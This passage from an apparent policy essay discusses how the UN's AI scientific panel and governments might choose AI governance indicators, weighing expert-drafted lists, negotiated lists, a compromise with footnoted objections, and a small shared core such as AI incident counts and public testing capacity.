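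The UN's guidance doesn't explain how the panel chooses its topics, which is probably the most serious problem for a stocktake. Tucker and colleagues think the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of harms from existing systems, and that this reflects the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. But the Fudan commentary praises the report for putting the global South at the centre. If the panel published its reasons for including each topic, readers could judge them. If it proposed indicators without giving reasons, any government that disliked one could blame the panel's membership.

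The critics have connections too. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear in brief notes on the article, which shows that basic disclosure takes little effort.

### Ways to settle the list

Governments could leave the choice to experts, as Japan wanted in Belém. Experts can reject an indicator that nobody can measure, and they have less reason to protect a particular country. But governments may ignore or replace a list they had no part in making. The argument about the Belém task force also shows that choosing the experts can be as political as choosing the indicators.

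Diplomats could negotiate the list instead. Governments that have agreed to an indicator are more likely to supply the data for it, which matters a great deal for indicators on incidents and testing bodies. The drawback is that each delegation can ask for a qualification. Many of the Belém indicators allow results to count "as an outcome of adaptation actions where applicable", so each country can decide when the phrase applies.

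While the UN was designing its panel, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise between these methods. Experts would draft the yearly report, and an advisory council would review it and add footnotes. The same rule would suit a list of indicators. A government that disliked an indicator could not delete it but could explain its objection in a note, much as Ireland's adviser recorded an objection to the first International AI Safety Report.

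Governments could also agree on a core of two or three indicators that nearly everyone has a reason to report, and let regions add their own. The core might include whether a public body can test AI systems and how many serious AI incidents occurred, counted under a common definition. California and New York have already coordinated on how to define an AI incident, so separate jurisdictions can coordinate on a definition. African governments could then add an indicator on local languages, and European governments could add one on companies' compliance with the AI Act.

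The core would also need an indicator of support, such as how many countries received help to train testers each year, to avoid the dispute over money that held up the adaptation indicators. Otherwise developing countries would again be reporting on gaps they can't afford to close. A small core would probably leave out capabilities and computing power, on which the United States and China disagree most, but independent trackers already measure both without asking governments.

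If governments can't agree even on that, they will end up with several lists, and the organisations that might write them already exist. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that focuses on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, and China has its new organisation. The UN's older forum on the information society has revised its indicators and started a two-year reporting cycle. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, already considers the scientific panel redundant because it covers the same topics as UNESCO and the ITU.

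Rival lists make it harder for one government to suppress a figure it dislikes, but they also let each government quote the list on which it looks best. This would do less damage if the lists shared definitions, so that an event counted as an incident in one was also counted in the others. One expert at the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. Common definitions would be a useful place to start.

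A small core of indicators that experts define before diplomats vote on it looks the most promising of these options, but the UN has little time to try it. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, in May 2027. Governments will consider the definitions of the adaptation indicators that November, so they may have to choose a method for AI six months before they know whether the Belém method has worked.
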